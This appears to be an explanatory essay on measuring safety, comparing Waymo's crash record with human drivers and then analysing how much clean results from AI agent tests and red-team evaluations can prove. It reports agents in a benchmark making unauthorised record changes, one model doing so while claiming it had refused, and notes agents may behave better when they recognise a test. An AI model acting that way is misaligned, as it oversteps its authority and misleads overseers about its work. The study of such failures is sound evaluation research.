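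### Building the human benchmark

The expected numbers in the table depend on how Waymo's researchers estimate crash rates for human drivers. They start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo's cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They then make three adjustments, each of which can change the expected numbers considerably.

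The comparisons with human drivers count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but adds two vehicles to the human record, whereas a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds only one vehicle to Waymo's. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make its cars look nearly twice as bad as they are.

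The second adjustment is for location. Robotaxis spend much of their time in dense districts where all drivers crash more often, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a county by how much its own cars drive there. The resulting benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but the researchers can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

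The third adjustment is for under-reporting. Federal researchers estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. That eight-point change is larger than the statistical interval allows in either direction, so the interval in the table understates the total uncertainty, though no plausible correction would eliminate the difference. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious-injury or airbag crashes. If police miss some of those too, the comparison slightly understates Waymo's reduction.

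Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because the police records used for human drivers leave out untouched vehicles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one crash that this rule would exclude. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in a lane. An SUV driving around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of the truck's passengers complained of back pain. Applying the same rule to both sides is reasonable, but the comparison won't show it if driverless cars cause more of these crashes than people do by stopping unexpectedly.

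### An outside check

Waymo did all of this analysis itself. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, published a separate analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers began with the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies had filed with the federal road safety agency from 2021 to 2024. These reports include trivial bumps that no human driver would mention to the police. The researchers removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes with the automation switched off, then read the remaining reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash.

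Of 736 crashes, 22% were judged to be the kind that would be reported to the police. Waymo's cars accounted for 89 of these, including 64 over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, who covered 222 billion miles in the same places and years. Allowing for chance variation in the 64 driverless crashes, Waymo's rate was between about 60% and 76% lower.

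The weak point is that someone has to read the reports and judge which crashes a reasonable person would report. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) repeated this step by having a language model grade the companies' reports against a written rubric. The model marked 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6% on the same basis. Raising the 64 crashes in that proportion gives 79, which lowers Waymo's reduction from 68% to 61%. For the two rates to be equal, IIHS's researchers would have had to exclude about two of every three crashes that belonged in the count.

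The results vary more by city than the overall figure suggests. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a sample that IIHS calls relatively small. Waymo's later data show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin across 21 million miles, so the early result was probably noise or a feature of minor crashes. The San Francisco result is harder to attribute to noise, because Waymo had driven a lot there. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in the city, but in injury crashes, and the two analyses may differ mainly because IIHS also counts minor ones. For injury crashes in all four cities together, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as the 82% Waymo reports.

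### Why the question about deaths is still open

The first fatal crash involving a self-driving car with nobody at the wheel happened in San Francisco in January 2025, NBC Bay Area reported. A speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a light, including a Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and less than a second later another vehicle ran over him and drove off, according to Boing Boing (2025). The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the side of a Waymo that had already slowed to 5 mph.

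Human drivers would probably have been involved in all three crashes too. But the human record includes drivers who were merely in the way, so a fair comparison has to include these crashes in Waymo's record.

In January 2026 Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, divided the 127 million miles Waymo had reported through September 2025 by its two fatal crashes and got one fatal crash every 64 million miles. American drivers average about one death every 80 million miles. Zipper reported that, by this simple calculation, Waymo's death rate was higher than that of human drivers.

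The two numbers have different units. Raifman's figure for Waymo is a rate of involvement in fatal crashes, while the figure for people is a rate of deaths. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, there has been one death in 200,000 miles but one fatal-crash involvement for every 100,000. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper, puts the human rate at one fatal-crash involvement every 56 million miles, which made Waymo look slightly safer at the time. The other way to match the units is to split each death among the vehicles in the crash. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, does this and assigns Waymo a third of a death for Tempe and a seventh for San Francisco, 0.47 in all.

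By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven more than twice as far, and the total number of fatal crashes in the cities its figures cover was still two. Even Raifman's mismatched division now gives Waymo the lower rate, at one fatal crash in 136 million miles. The result reversed within nine months without another fatal crash in those cities, so the measure is not yet very informative.

After two fatal-crash involvements, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 6.3 divided by the miles driven, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. The human rate is 1.8 per 100 million miles (one per 56 million). Waymo's rate could therefore be about 30% worse than the human rate, although the best estimate is that it is 59% better. Human drivers would have averaged 4.8 involvements over this distance, and a fleet with the same rate would have had two or fewer about 14% of the time. The record therefore suggests that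 Waymo's rate is lower, but the evidence falls well short of the usual statistical standard.

The Dallas crash doesn't count in this calculation because it happened after June, in a city whose miles Waymo's total leaves out. With three crashes, Waymo would need about 430 million miles to bring the upper bound down to the human rate. Waymo says its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, so they would reach that total in spring 2027 if no fourth crash occurs. A fourth would raise the requirement to about 510 million. Even then, critics could fairly ask for a human rate that matches the streets Waymo uses, because the 56 million figure is a national average that includes freeways and country roads.

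Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, told Zipper that the company had not driven enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Koopman estimated that clear comparisons would take around 2 billion miles. That is close to the 1.8 billion needed to show a halving of the death rate with an exact test, so the estimate is reasonable for someone who expects a moderate improvement. If the cars cut deaths by 80%, about 580 million miles would be enough.

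Koopman was also more pessimistic in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, writing that at the deployment rates of the time Waymo would need about 20 years with no deaths to match average human drivers. If that estimate rests on the usual 275 million miles, it implies about 14 million miles a year. The required total was about right, but the fleet has since grown, and Waymo's cars now drive 14 million miles in less than a month.

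The Argument contends that the dispute over deaths is irrelevant because cars with far fewer serious crashes will very likely kill fewer people. That is probably right, but it uses injuries as a proxy for deaths, and two of Waymo's three serious crashes appear to have been the fatal ones.

### The critics' other objections

Henry Liu of the University of Michigan complains that Waymo controls the information it releases, and that nobody has published an unbiased, transparent analysis. Waymo answers that its crash counts come from reports it must file by law, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the work. Timothy Lee of Understanding AI, whose site has found occasional errors in how Waymo classified crashes, told The Argument that nothing obvious was missing from the crash statistics. The IIHS study has since met part of Liu's objection, but it still relied on Waymo for the mileage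 and on the companies' own descriptions of their crashes, which can mislead. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but Jang found that the language model's classifications, based on the company's account, matched that record in only 7.

Liu also points out that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, while people drive everywhere. Waymo's benchmark for injuries largely accounts for this difference because it excludes freeways and gives the most weight to the areas where the cars drive most. The results provide little evidence about faster roads, where Waymo has driven few miles so far.

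A harder problem is that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, which Koopman expects to cut harm to occupants to a third of that in ordinary taxis. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. This is a strong reply, because airbag crashes are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Among the more serious driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 in Jang's data, someone was hurt in 28% overall but in 44% of those with a passenger in the driverless car. If Waymo's cars had always carried passengers, and injuries had risen in that proportion, it would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, and the reduction would be 72%. Also dropping the correction for under-reporting lowers it to 59%. This estimate is rough because occupied trips may differ from empty ones in other ways, but critics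 would have to find several more errors of that size to eliminate the reduction.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University objects that the published rates leave out how much help the cars get from people in remote centres. Waymo says that these people give the car information in unusual situations, and that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found the programme in line with industry practice. The audit doesn't resolve Cummings's objection, because Waymo has not published how often its cars request remote help or how many helpers it employs per car. The crash record fairly measures the cars and their helpers together, but it does not predict what would happen if the same helpers covered ten times as many cars. Koopman and Liu raise a similar doubt about software updates, since the cars now on the road run somewhat different software from those that drove the early miles.

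People also disagree about whether crash comparisons should account for fault. Understanding AI read the reports on 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's data fit this pattern. Injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the benchmark (15 against 404), while front-to-rear crashes are only 48% below it (88 against 169). Counting only crashes that were a Waymo's fault would make its record look better still. Koopman's *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* lists arguments against doing so, the first being that society usually counts deaths per mile regardless of blame. Waymo's main comparison also ignores fault, which avoids having to decide who was to blame for each crash.

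Finally, a lower crash rate reduces total harm only if mileage doesn't grow too much. Zipper warns that pleasant robotaxis will lead people to travel more by car. Waymo replies that total traffic would have to rise by over 80% before crashes increased, but this understates its case. At 18% of the human injury rate, its cars could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes went up. The calculation is less favorable for trips that people would otherwise have made by train.

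### What made driving measurable

Researchers could settle the question about injuries because they knew the injury rate for human drivers, companies had to report their crashes, miles are easy to count, and the difference between driverless cars and human drivers was large. Each of these conditions has been missing somewhere in the same industry.

The known human rate is an average over all drivers. There is no public rate for taxi drivers or for sober, attentive drivers, so comparisons between Waymo and those groups are less certain. In July 2026 a New York group, Impact NYC, claimed that Waymo's cars had a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than the city's taxis and other hired cars. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says the claim is wrong. By Waymo's count, it has had one such crash every 90 million miles, about a twentieth of the ordinary human rate,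 and it would be remarkable if New York's hired drivers did better.

Crash reports and mileage figures are useful only together. Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS data, but IIHS could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise never had to disclose its mileage. Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Tesla files crash reports in the United States with most of the important details blacked out. Waymo discloses its driverless mileage voluntarily. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

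The size of the effect mattered as much as the quality of the data. Human drivers have a serious crash about once every 5 million miles in the places Waymo serves. If a fleet had 95% fewer serious crashes, about 14 million miles would give a good chance of showing that it was safer than human drivers. With only 20% fewer, that would take more than twice the 271 million miles Waymo has driven, and the record at 271 million would probably show no clear difference.

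Waymo gathered nearly all this evidence after it put the cars into service. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its researchers' first comparison of this kind, which Jang cites, appeared in 2024 and covered 7.1 million miles. By the end of 2025 the total was 170.7 million by Waymo's count, and another 100 million followed in the first half of 2026. Test miles with a safety driver would not have fully replaced these miles, because the safety driver is there to prevent the crashes that the test is meant to count. Waymo uses other evidence, which it sets out in a safety case, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and later checks that judgement against the crash record.

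## What tests of AI agents have the power to detect

Road safety researchers measure exposure in miles, but AI agents have no equally standard unit. Testers can count runs, actions or irreversible actions, and the same test with no failures gives a different upper bound on the failure rate depending on which they count.

### Runs, actions and irreversible actions

A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish. Most tests count runs, because a tester can start each one in a fresh copy of the environment, which keeps the trials roughly independent. But a run may take one action or hundreds, and many runs never give the agent a chance to destroy anything. A count of runs also doesn't show which tasks the agent did. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy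 is 94% on a test of 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, but 86% if those numbers are swapped. An agent's measured failure rate similarly depends on the share of test tasks that involve deleting or sending something.

An action, or tool call, is a single step within a run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Anthropic counted calls because it cannot reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session. Its figures therefore give the most weight to agents that take many steps, and they cannot show how steps combine, even though severity often depends on this. Each of Knight Capital's orders was valid by itself, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that several agents together can carry out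 actions that none of them could alone.

Of the units in which a failure rate can be expressed, the irreversible action is the closest to severity. The choice of unit hardly matters for the payment agent, which sends one payment per run, but it matters a great deal for an agent doing general office work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) analysed 2,158 recorded runs containing 12,076 tool calls, or 5.6 per run. At that rate, if 0.8% of calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, 300,000 runs contain only about 13,400 irreversible actions. If no failures occurred in those runs, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 100,000 per run, but 1 in 4,500 per irreversible action. The conversion is rough because the number of calls per run and the share that are irreversible come from different agents.

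People also disagree about which actions are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes according to how fully someone could undo their effects. Sufi then reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools, agreeing with the draft class for only 75. Sufi put 65 tools in the most severe class, where the draft had put at most 34 of them. An AI system suggested most of Sufi's ratings, so the review was not an independent check, but it shows that changing the reviewer could nearly double a count of irreversible actions. Some of the disagreement is about what "undo" means. Deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it, and restoring an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work.

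For harms that take several steps, testers also need to know how much progress an agent keeps after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, such as an agent setting up its own computing infrastructure. Testers start the agent ten times at each step, and it fails all 40 times. At 97.5% confidence, that record is compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% at every step. If any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 16,600. It could then make 169 attempts at individual steps before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. If it keeps its progress, the four successes don't have to be consecutive, and the limit is 10 attempts. The same 40 tests therefore justify allowing about 17 times as many attempts when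 a failure erases the agent's progress.

### What a clean record costs

Money limits agent testing more than time does, because testers can run thousands of copies at once. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. The table uses that price, and the number of clean runs comes from the exact formula that the rule of three approximates.

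The last two columns show how soon a service already in use would reach the same count. Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, handles more than 2 million customer queries a week, by the company's count (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Salesforce's help agent, a smaller deployment, started in October 2024 (Salesforce, *2 Million Conversations Handled by Agentforce, and We’re Just Getting Started*) and had reached 1 million conversations by July 2025 (Fortune, 2025), or about 3,700 a day.

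| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Clean runs needed | Cost at $1.84 a run | Time at Fin's volume | Time at Salesforce's volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $550 | 2 minutes | 2 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $5,500 | 15 minutes | 19 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $55,000 | 2.5 hours | 8 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $551,000 | 1 day | 81 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | $5.5 million | 10 days | 2.2 years |
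| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $55 million | 105 days | 22 years |

The company with the payment agent could reasonably pay $551,000 to rule out misdirected payments at a rate of 1 in 100,000, because payments misdirected at that rate would cost it $2 million a year. Ruling out the batch error at a rate of 1 in 10 million would cost $55 million, more than the $50 million one such error loses.

Prices vary widely around $1.84. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a median of $0.44 for an airline customer-service task and $3.26 for a software repair, though one model cost $32 per repair. The bottom row would cost $13 million at the airline price and $98 million at the median repair price. Those prices cover only the fees for running the agent. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents do harm while completing their tasks, 30% of the spending went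 on other models that proposed and judged the test cases. Models may get cheaper, but if prices fell tenfold, the same budget would cover only one more row of the table.

Actual tests fall near the top of the table. According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failure, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 670. If a developer retrains a model to be safer and neither version fails in 2,000 runs, the developer cannot tell from these runs whether the retraining helped. Agent benchmarks are often even smaller. An agent that did each of the 50 airline tasks once without causing harm would have an upper bound of 5.8%.

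Efforts to make benchmarks cheaper can make this worse. Ndzomga recommends ranking agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents completed, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and hardly changes the ranking. This is sensible for measuring skill, because nearly every agent passes the easy tasks. But companies hand those tasks over to agents first, and a benchmark without them provides no evidence about how agents fail on them.

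### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

An upper bound shows which failure rates a test excludes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a result should change someone's belief that a system is safe. (In a red-team evaluation, testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour.)

Kaur compares two hypotheses. Either the system is unsafe and does harm at a rate p, or it is acceptable and does harm at a lower rate, rp. Kaur mostly sets r to 0.5, so the acceptable system does half as much harm. The chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n for the unsafe system and (1 − rp)^n for the acceptable one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

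Λ = ((1 − p) / (1 − rp))^n

Multiplying the odds before the test that the system is unsafe by the ratio Λ gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence of safety.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests for chatbots, has 520 prompts. With p at 1 in 1,000, a clean result on all 520 has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. If the system was initially judged equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, this result lowers the probability that it is unsafe from 50% to 44%. The table repeats the calculation for other rates and gives the number of clean trials needed to reduce the odds further.

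| Harm rate if unsafe | Chance it is unsafe after 520 clean trials, starting from 50% | Clean trials to halve the odds | Clean trials to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 49.9% | 138,629 | 921,028 |

Kaur next fixes the largest number of trials that anyone could afford, N, and the likelihood ratio that a clean result has to reach, τ. For small rates, rearranging the formula gives the lowest harm rate at which a clean result can reach that standard:

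p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N (1 − r))

With 100,000 trials, the lowest harm rate at which a test can halve the odds is 0.693 divided by 50,000, or about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, no test of that size can halve the odds, even if every trial is clean. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds within a given budget.

The boundary depends on both assumptions. Halving the odds is a weak standard, since it moves someone only from 50% to 33%. Kaur derives a stricter one from how bad each kind of error is. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, someone starting at 50% should release it only after the odds have fallen a hundredfold. The boundary then rises to about 9 in 100,000. But 100,000 runs at $1.84 each cost only $184,000, and a company that spent ten times as much would lower either boundary tenfold. Certification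 below the boundary, which Kaur describes as impossible, would be merely expensive for many companies. It is out of reach for the batch error, because even halving the odds would take about 14 million clean runs and $25 million.

A single failure can be more informative than a long clean record. With 520 prompts and a rate of 1 in 1,000, one harmful response multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 1.54. As harms get rarer, this multiplier approaches 2, while the effect of a clean result shrinks to nothing. At a rate of 1 in 100, an unsafe system would produce about five harmful responses in 520, so seeing only one is evidence of safety, as is seeing none. Kaur also finds that the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as the single harmful response at that rate.

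Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one, which is harder. Kaur simulated this comparison on eight published test suites, assuming that one model does harm on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%. The statistical power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. AdvBench had 22.6%, so it would miss a real halving of the harm rate more than three times in four. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. These percentages depend on the assumed rates and the number of prompts, so they don't rank the suites. XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

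Small differences are also hard to detect in tests of agents, even in ordinary success rates. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) studied which action gives an agent the best chance of recovering from a failure. The success rates of different actions typically differed by 5 to 10 percentage points, and establishing which was best would take hundreds or thousands of runs of each. A pilot with 32 runs of each action at 12 decision points did not establish the best action at any of them after correction for the 12 comparisons.

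### Why a sharper test beats a longer one

A clean result is strong evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would probably have failed. In ordinary use an unsafe system rarely fails, so each clean run adds little evidence. Testers learn far more from a test that an unsafe system usually fails and a safe one usually passes.

Suppose testers want to know whether an office agent wrongly treats a father and son with the same name and address as duplicates. Such a pair may never appear in ordinary records, but testers can create one. Say an agent with this fault deletes one of the two records 90% of the time, and a sound agent does so 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio of one clean result is then (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1), or 1/9. By Kaur's calculation, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000 as that one result provides about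 the fault. Two independent clean results would together cut the odds of the fault by a factor of 81.

The gap between the two agents' failure rates matters more than how often the test provokes a failure. If the faulty agent fails 90% of the time and the sound one 85%, five clean tests cut the odds that an agent is faulty only about eightfold, less than one clean test did in the earlier example. If both fail equally often, a clean result provides no evidence. Developers often report only how often an attack succeeds, so readers cannot tell whether the test distinguishes faulty agents from sound ones.

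To measure how often a faulty agent would fail the test, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the fault. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The failure rate of an acceptable system is even harder to establish. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean result is also weaker evidence than the formula indicates. Only independent attempts count as separate trials, so an expert who tries a hundred approaches, adapting each to the last, has carried out one trial.

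The father-and-son test provides evidence about one fault. To estimate the failure rate in use, testers would also need to know how often such pairs occur among real customers. The test also does not protect against faults that nobody thought of.

### Knowing which task to repeat

In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) measured how often agents damage a company's records, using AgentRelBench, a benchmark of 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT-support software. Each run starts with a fresh database. When the run ends, a program compares the database with the original and counts any change outside the task's permitted list as damage. No language model does any grading. In 12 of 16 runs of the main task, Llama 3.3 70B made a forbidden change while saying it had refused, so anyone grading the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal.

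In the main task, the agent receives two requests. It should reopen a support incident, which is allowed, and decline to move forward a change to an IT system, which needs a board's approval and has none. Models from all six families that Khurdi tested did damage on this task in some runs. DeepSeek V3.2 passed the original benchmark's success checks on all 32 of its runs, yet made unauthorised changes in four of them, a damage rate of 12.5%.

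Much of this damage was mild. In 18 of the 20 damaging runs by the three models in Khurdi's main analysis, the agent altered notes or plans attached to the records but didn't change the status of the unapproved change. Khurdi treats such edits as irreversible because nobody can supply the missing authorisation afterwards, but many companies would call them minor. In one run on a different task, the agent reassigned 189 cases that it should have left alone, yet this counts as a single damaging run of low severity. The benchmark therefore measures how often damage happens much better than it measures how bad the damage is.

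In 2,128 runs of nine models, no model did damage on every run of any task. The highest rate was 12 runs in 16. A tester who ran each task once would have missed many of the faults. Across the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage during development, an average of 80% of runs did no damage.

Khurdi set the criteria in advance and held back three models to confirm the findings: Mistral Small 24B, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2. These models produced damage in only five combinations, and a single run missed it 57.5% of the time. Khurdi had required at least eight combinations, and so reports the 57.5% figure as underpowered. Five is also too few to show that tasks which fail every time are rare. None of the five failed every time, but that result is compatible with up to 45% of damaging combinations doing so. Khurdi also designed the tasks to make damage common, so the rates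 are weak evidence about ordinary office work.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are exploratory because Khurdi's plan excluded both models from the confirmatory analysis. Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage only on the main task, in 5 of 32 runs (15.6%, with a 95% interval from 5.3% to 32.8%). In at least four of those five runs, it altered the status of the unapproved change.

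A tester who repeated that task would soon find the fault. The chance of n clean runs is 0.844^n, which first falls below 5% at 18 runs. Those 18 runs would cost $33 at $1.84 each. The tester would need only 8 runs at one end of the interval and about 55 at the other.

But the tester would first have to pick that task. Suppose an agent does 1,000 kinds of task equally often and only one of them has this fault. The agent would then fail in about 1 in 6,400 runs, and a tester who chose tasks at random would need about 19,200 runs, costing $35,000, for the same chance of catching the fault. Khurdi's study may also have missed faults, because Opus 4.6 attempted 14 of the 20 tasks only eight times each. A fault as common as the one it showed has a 26% chance of not appearing in eight runs. The one damaging task found among the 20 is therefore a minimum for Opus 4.6.

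### No agreed human rate or measure of exposure

There is no agreed figure, as there is for driving, for how often people fail at the work agents do, such as by misdirecting payments, deleting the wrong records or pushing through unapproved changes. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that research on keeping AI systems to human intentions lacks both actuarial base rates and well-defined failures to count. Navaie adds that no set of tests can "close the denominator of the failure probability", because capable systems can receive an unlimited variety of inputs.

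That is persuasive for a general-purpose assistant, but less so for an agent with a narrow operating domain. A payment agent's errors can be counted per payment, and a company that has employed clerks for years may have records of their errors. It could use its clerks as the benchmark, provided it looks for their mistakes as thoroughly as the agent's. Otherwise, as with unreported crashes, the agent will look worse than it is.

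A company without such records could calculate the error rate it can allow from the loss it would accept. If it makes 10 million payments a year, loses $20,000 on each misdirected one, and would accept losing $100,000 a year, it can allow one error in 2 million payments. Demonstrating an error rate that low would take 6 million clean runs and cost $11 million. Few companies would spend that much to confirm that losses stay within $100,000 a year, so they will accept weaker evidence.

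Exposure figures from different sources are also hard to compare. SiliconANGLE reports that Fin reaches 2 million resolutions a week, meaning queries the agent settled, while Verdict reports 2 million conversations. Fin's reported resolution rate is 76%, so 2 million conversations would produce about 1.5 million resolutions. Anthropic counted tool calls in its study of autonomy, but a later Anthropic study of its coding agent covers about 400,000 sessions and reports average use of 20 hours a week. Nobody can convert between tool calls and sessions without knowing how many calls a session contains.

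Published safety results often leave out the counts. Kaur looked through nine developers' documents and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials, Anthropic's 2023 report that Claude 2 had given a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. The rate per response is more relevant to users, and it could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%, depending on how many of the five responses were harmful for each of the four prompts.

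## Why a trial may count for less than the arithmetic assumes

Anthropic's test of Claude 2 collected five responses to each prompt, so its 1,640 responses were not 1,640 independent trials. A prompt that gets one harmful answer is more likely than other prompts to get another. The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, that they resemble real use, that the system stays the same afterwards, and that it behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. If any of these assumptions is false, the formula still gives an upper bound, but only a larger or better trial would justify it.

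### Similar tasks and identical copies

Suppose a tester runs n trials in groups of m similar tasks. Score each trial 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so that a single trial has variance p(1 − p). If any two trials in a group have correlation r, their covariance is r p(1 − p). A group contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so the number of failures in it has variance

m p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

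The n/m groups are independent of one another. Adding their variances and dividing by n² gives the variance of the measured failure rate:

(p(1 − p) / n) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

With independent trials the last factor would be 1. The correlated trials are therefore only as precise as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If r was 0.5 in the Claude 2 test, the 1,640 responses were worth about 547.

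Testers often turn a small set of tasks into a large one by changing the details. Suppose the company with the payment agent generates 300,000 test invoices by varying the names, dates and amounts on a smaller number of templates. The effective sample size depends on how many variants it makes of each template.

| Variants per template | Templates | Effective trials if r = 0.01 | If r = 0.1 | If r = 0.5 |
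|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 275,000 | 158,000 | 54,500 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 151,000 | 27,500 | 5,900 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 27,300 | 3,000 | 600 |

With 100 variants of each template and a correlation of 0.1 between variants of the same template, a trial with no failures puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 9,200, instead of the 1 in 100,000 it would be if the tasks were independent. Making more variants of the same 3,000 templates would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of templates divided by the correlation, or 30,000.

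The right value of r depends on how the agent fails. If a few templates contain something the agent sometimes mishandles, and the others never cause a failure, r is roughly the chance that the agent fails on a run of one of those few templates. In Khurdi's study, Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task, which would make r about 0.16.

The formula describes the precision of a measured rate, so it only approximates the value of a clean record. The approximation is good for faulty templates, where an exact calculation for the 3,000 templates gives a bound of 1 in 10,000. Other patterns reduce the record's value much less. If the variants succeed or fail together on one template in ten and are independent on the rest, r still averages 0.1, but a clean record counts for as much as about 270,000 independent trials.

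Identical copies cause the same problem once the agent is in use. All copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers set in training), so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. If a large supplier changes its invoice layout, every copy may start taking the account number from the wrong box.

Suppose the payment agent's 100 misdirected payments a year come in two bursts of 50, each set off by a change of this kind. The average failure rate is still 1 in 100,000, but an eleven-day trial of 300,000 payments now has a 94% chance of missing both bursts and finding no failures, compared with 5% if failures were independent. Running more copies at once would shorten the trial, but it would also leave fewer days on which a supplier might change something.

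### Conditions that the trial left out

Suppose the company runs its trial in January, and one payment in 1,000 over the whole year is of a kind that January doesn't contain, such as a year-end tax settlement. The trial is no evidence about those payments, and as far as it can show, the agent might get every one wrong. The upper bound for the year is then

0.999 × (1 / 100,000) + 0.001 × 1

or about 1 in 990, which 3,000 fully representative payments would also have given. Nobody expects the agent to fail on every tax settlement, but the company needs some other evidence to rule it out. Another million payments in January wouldn't help.

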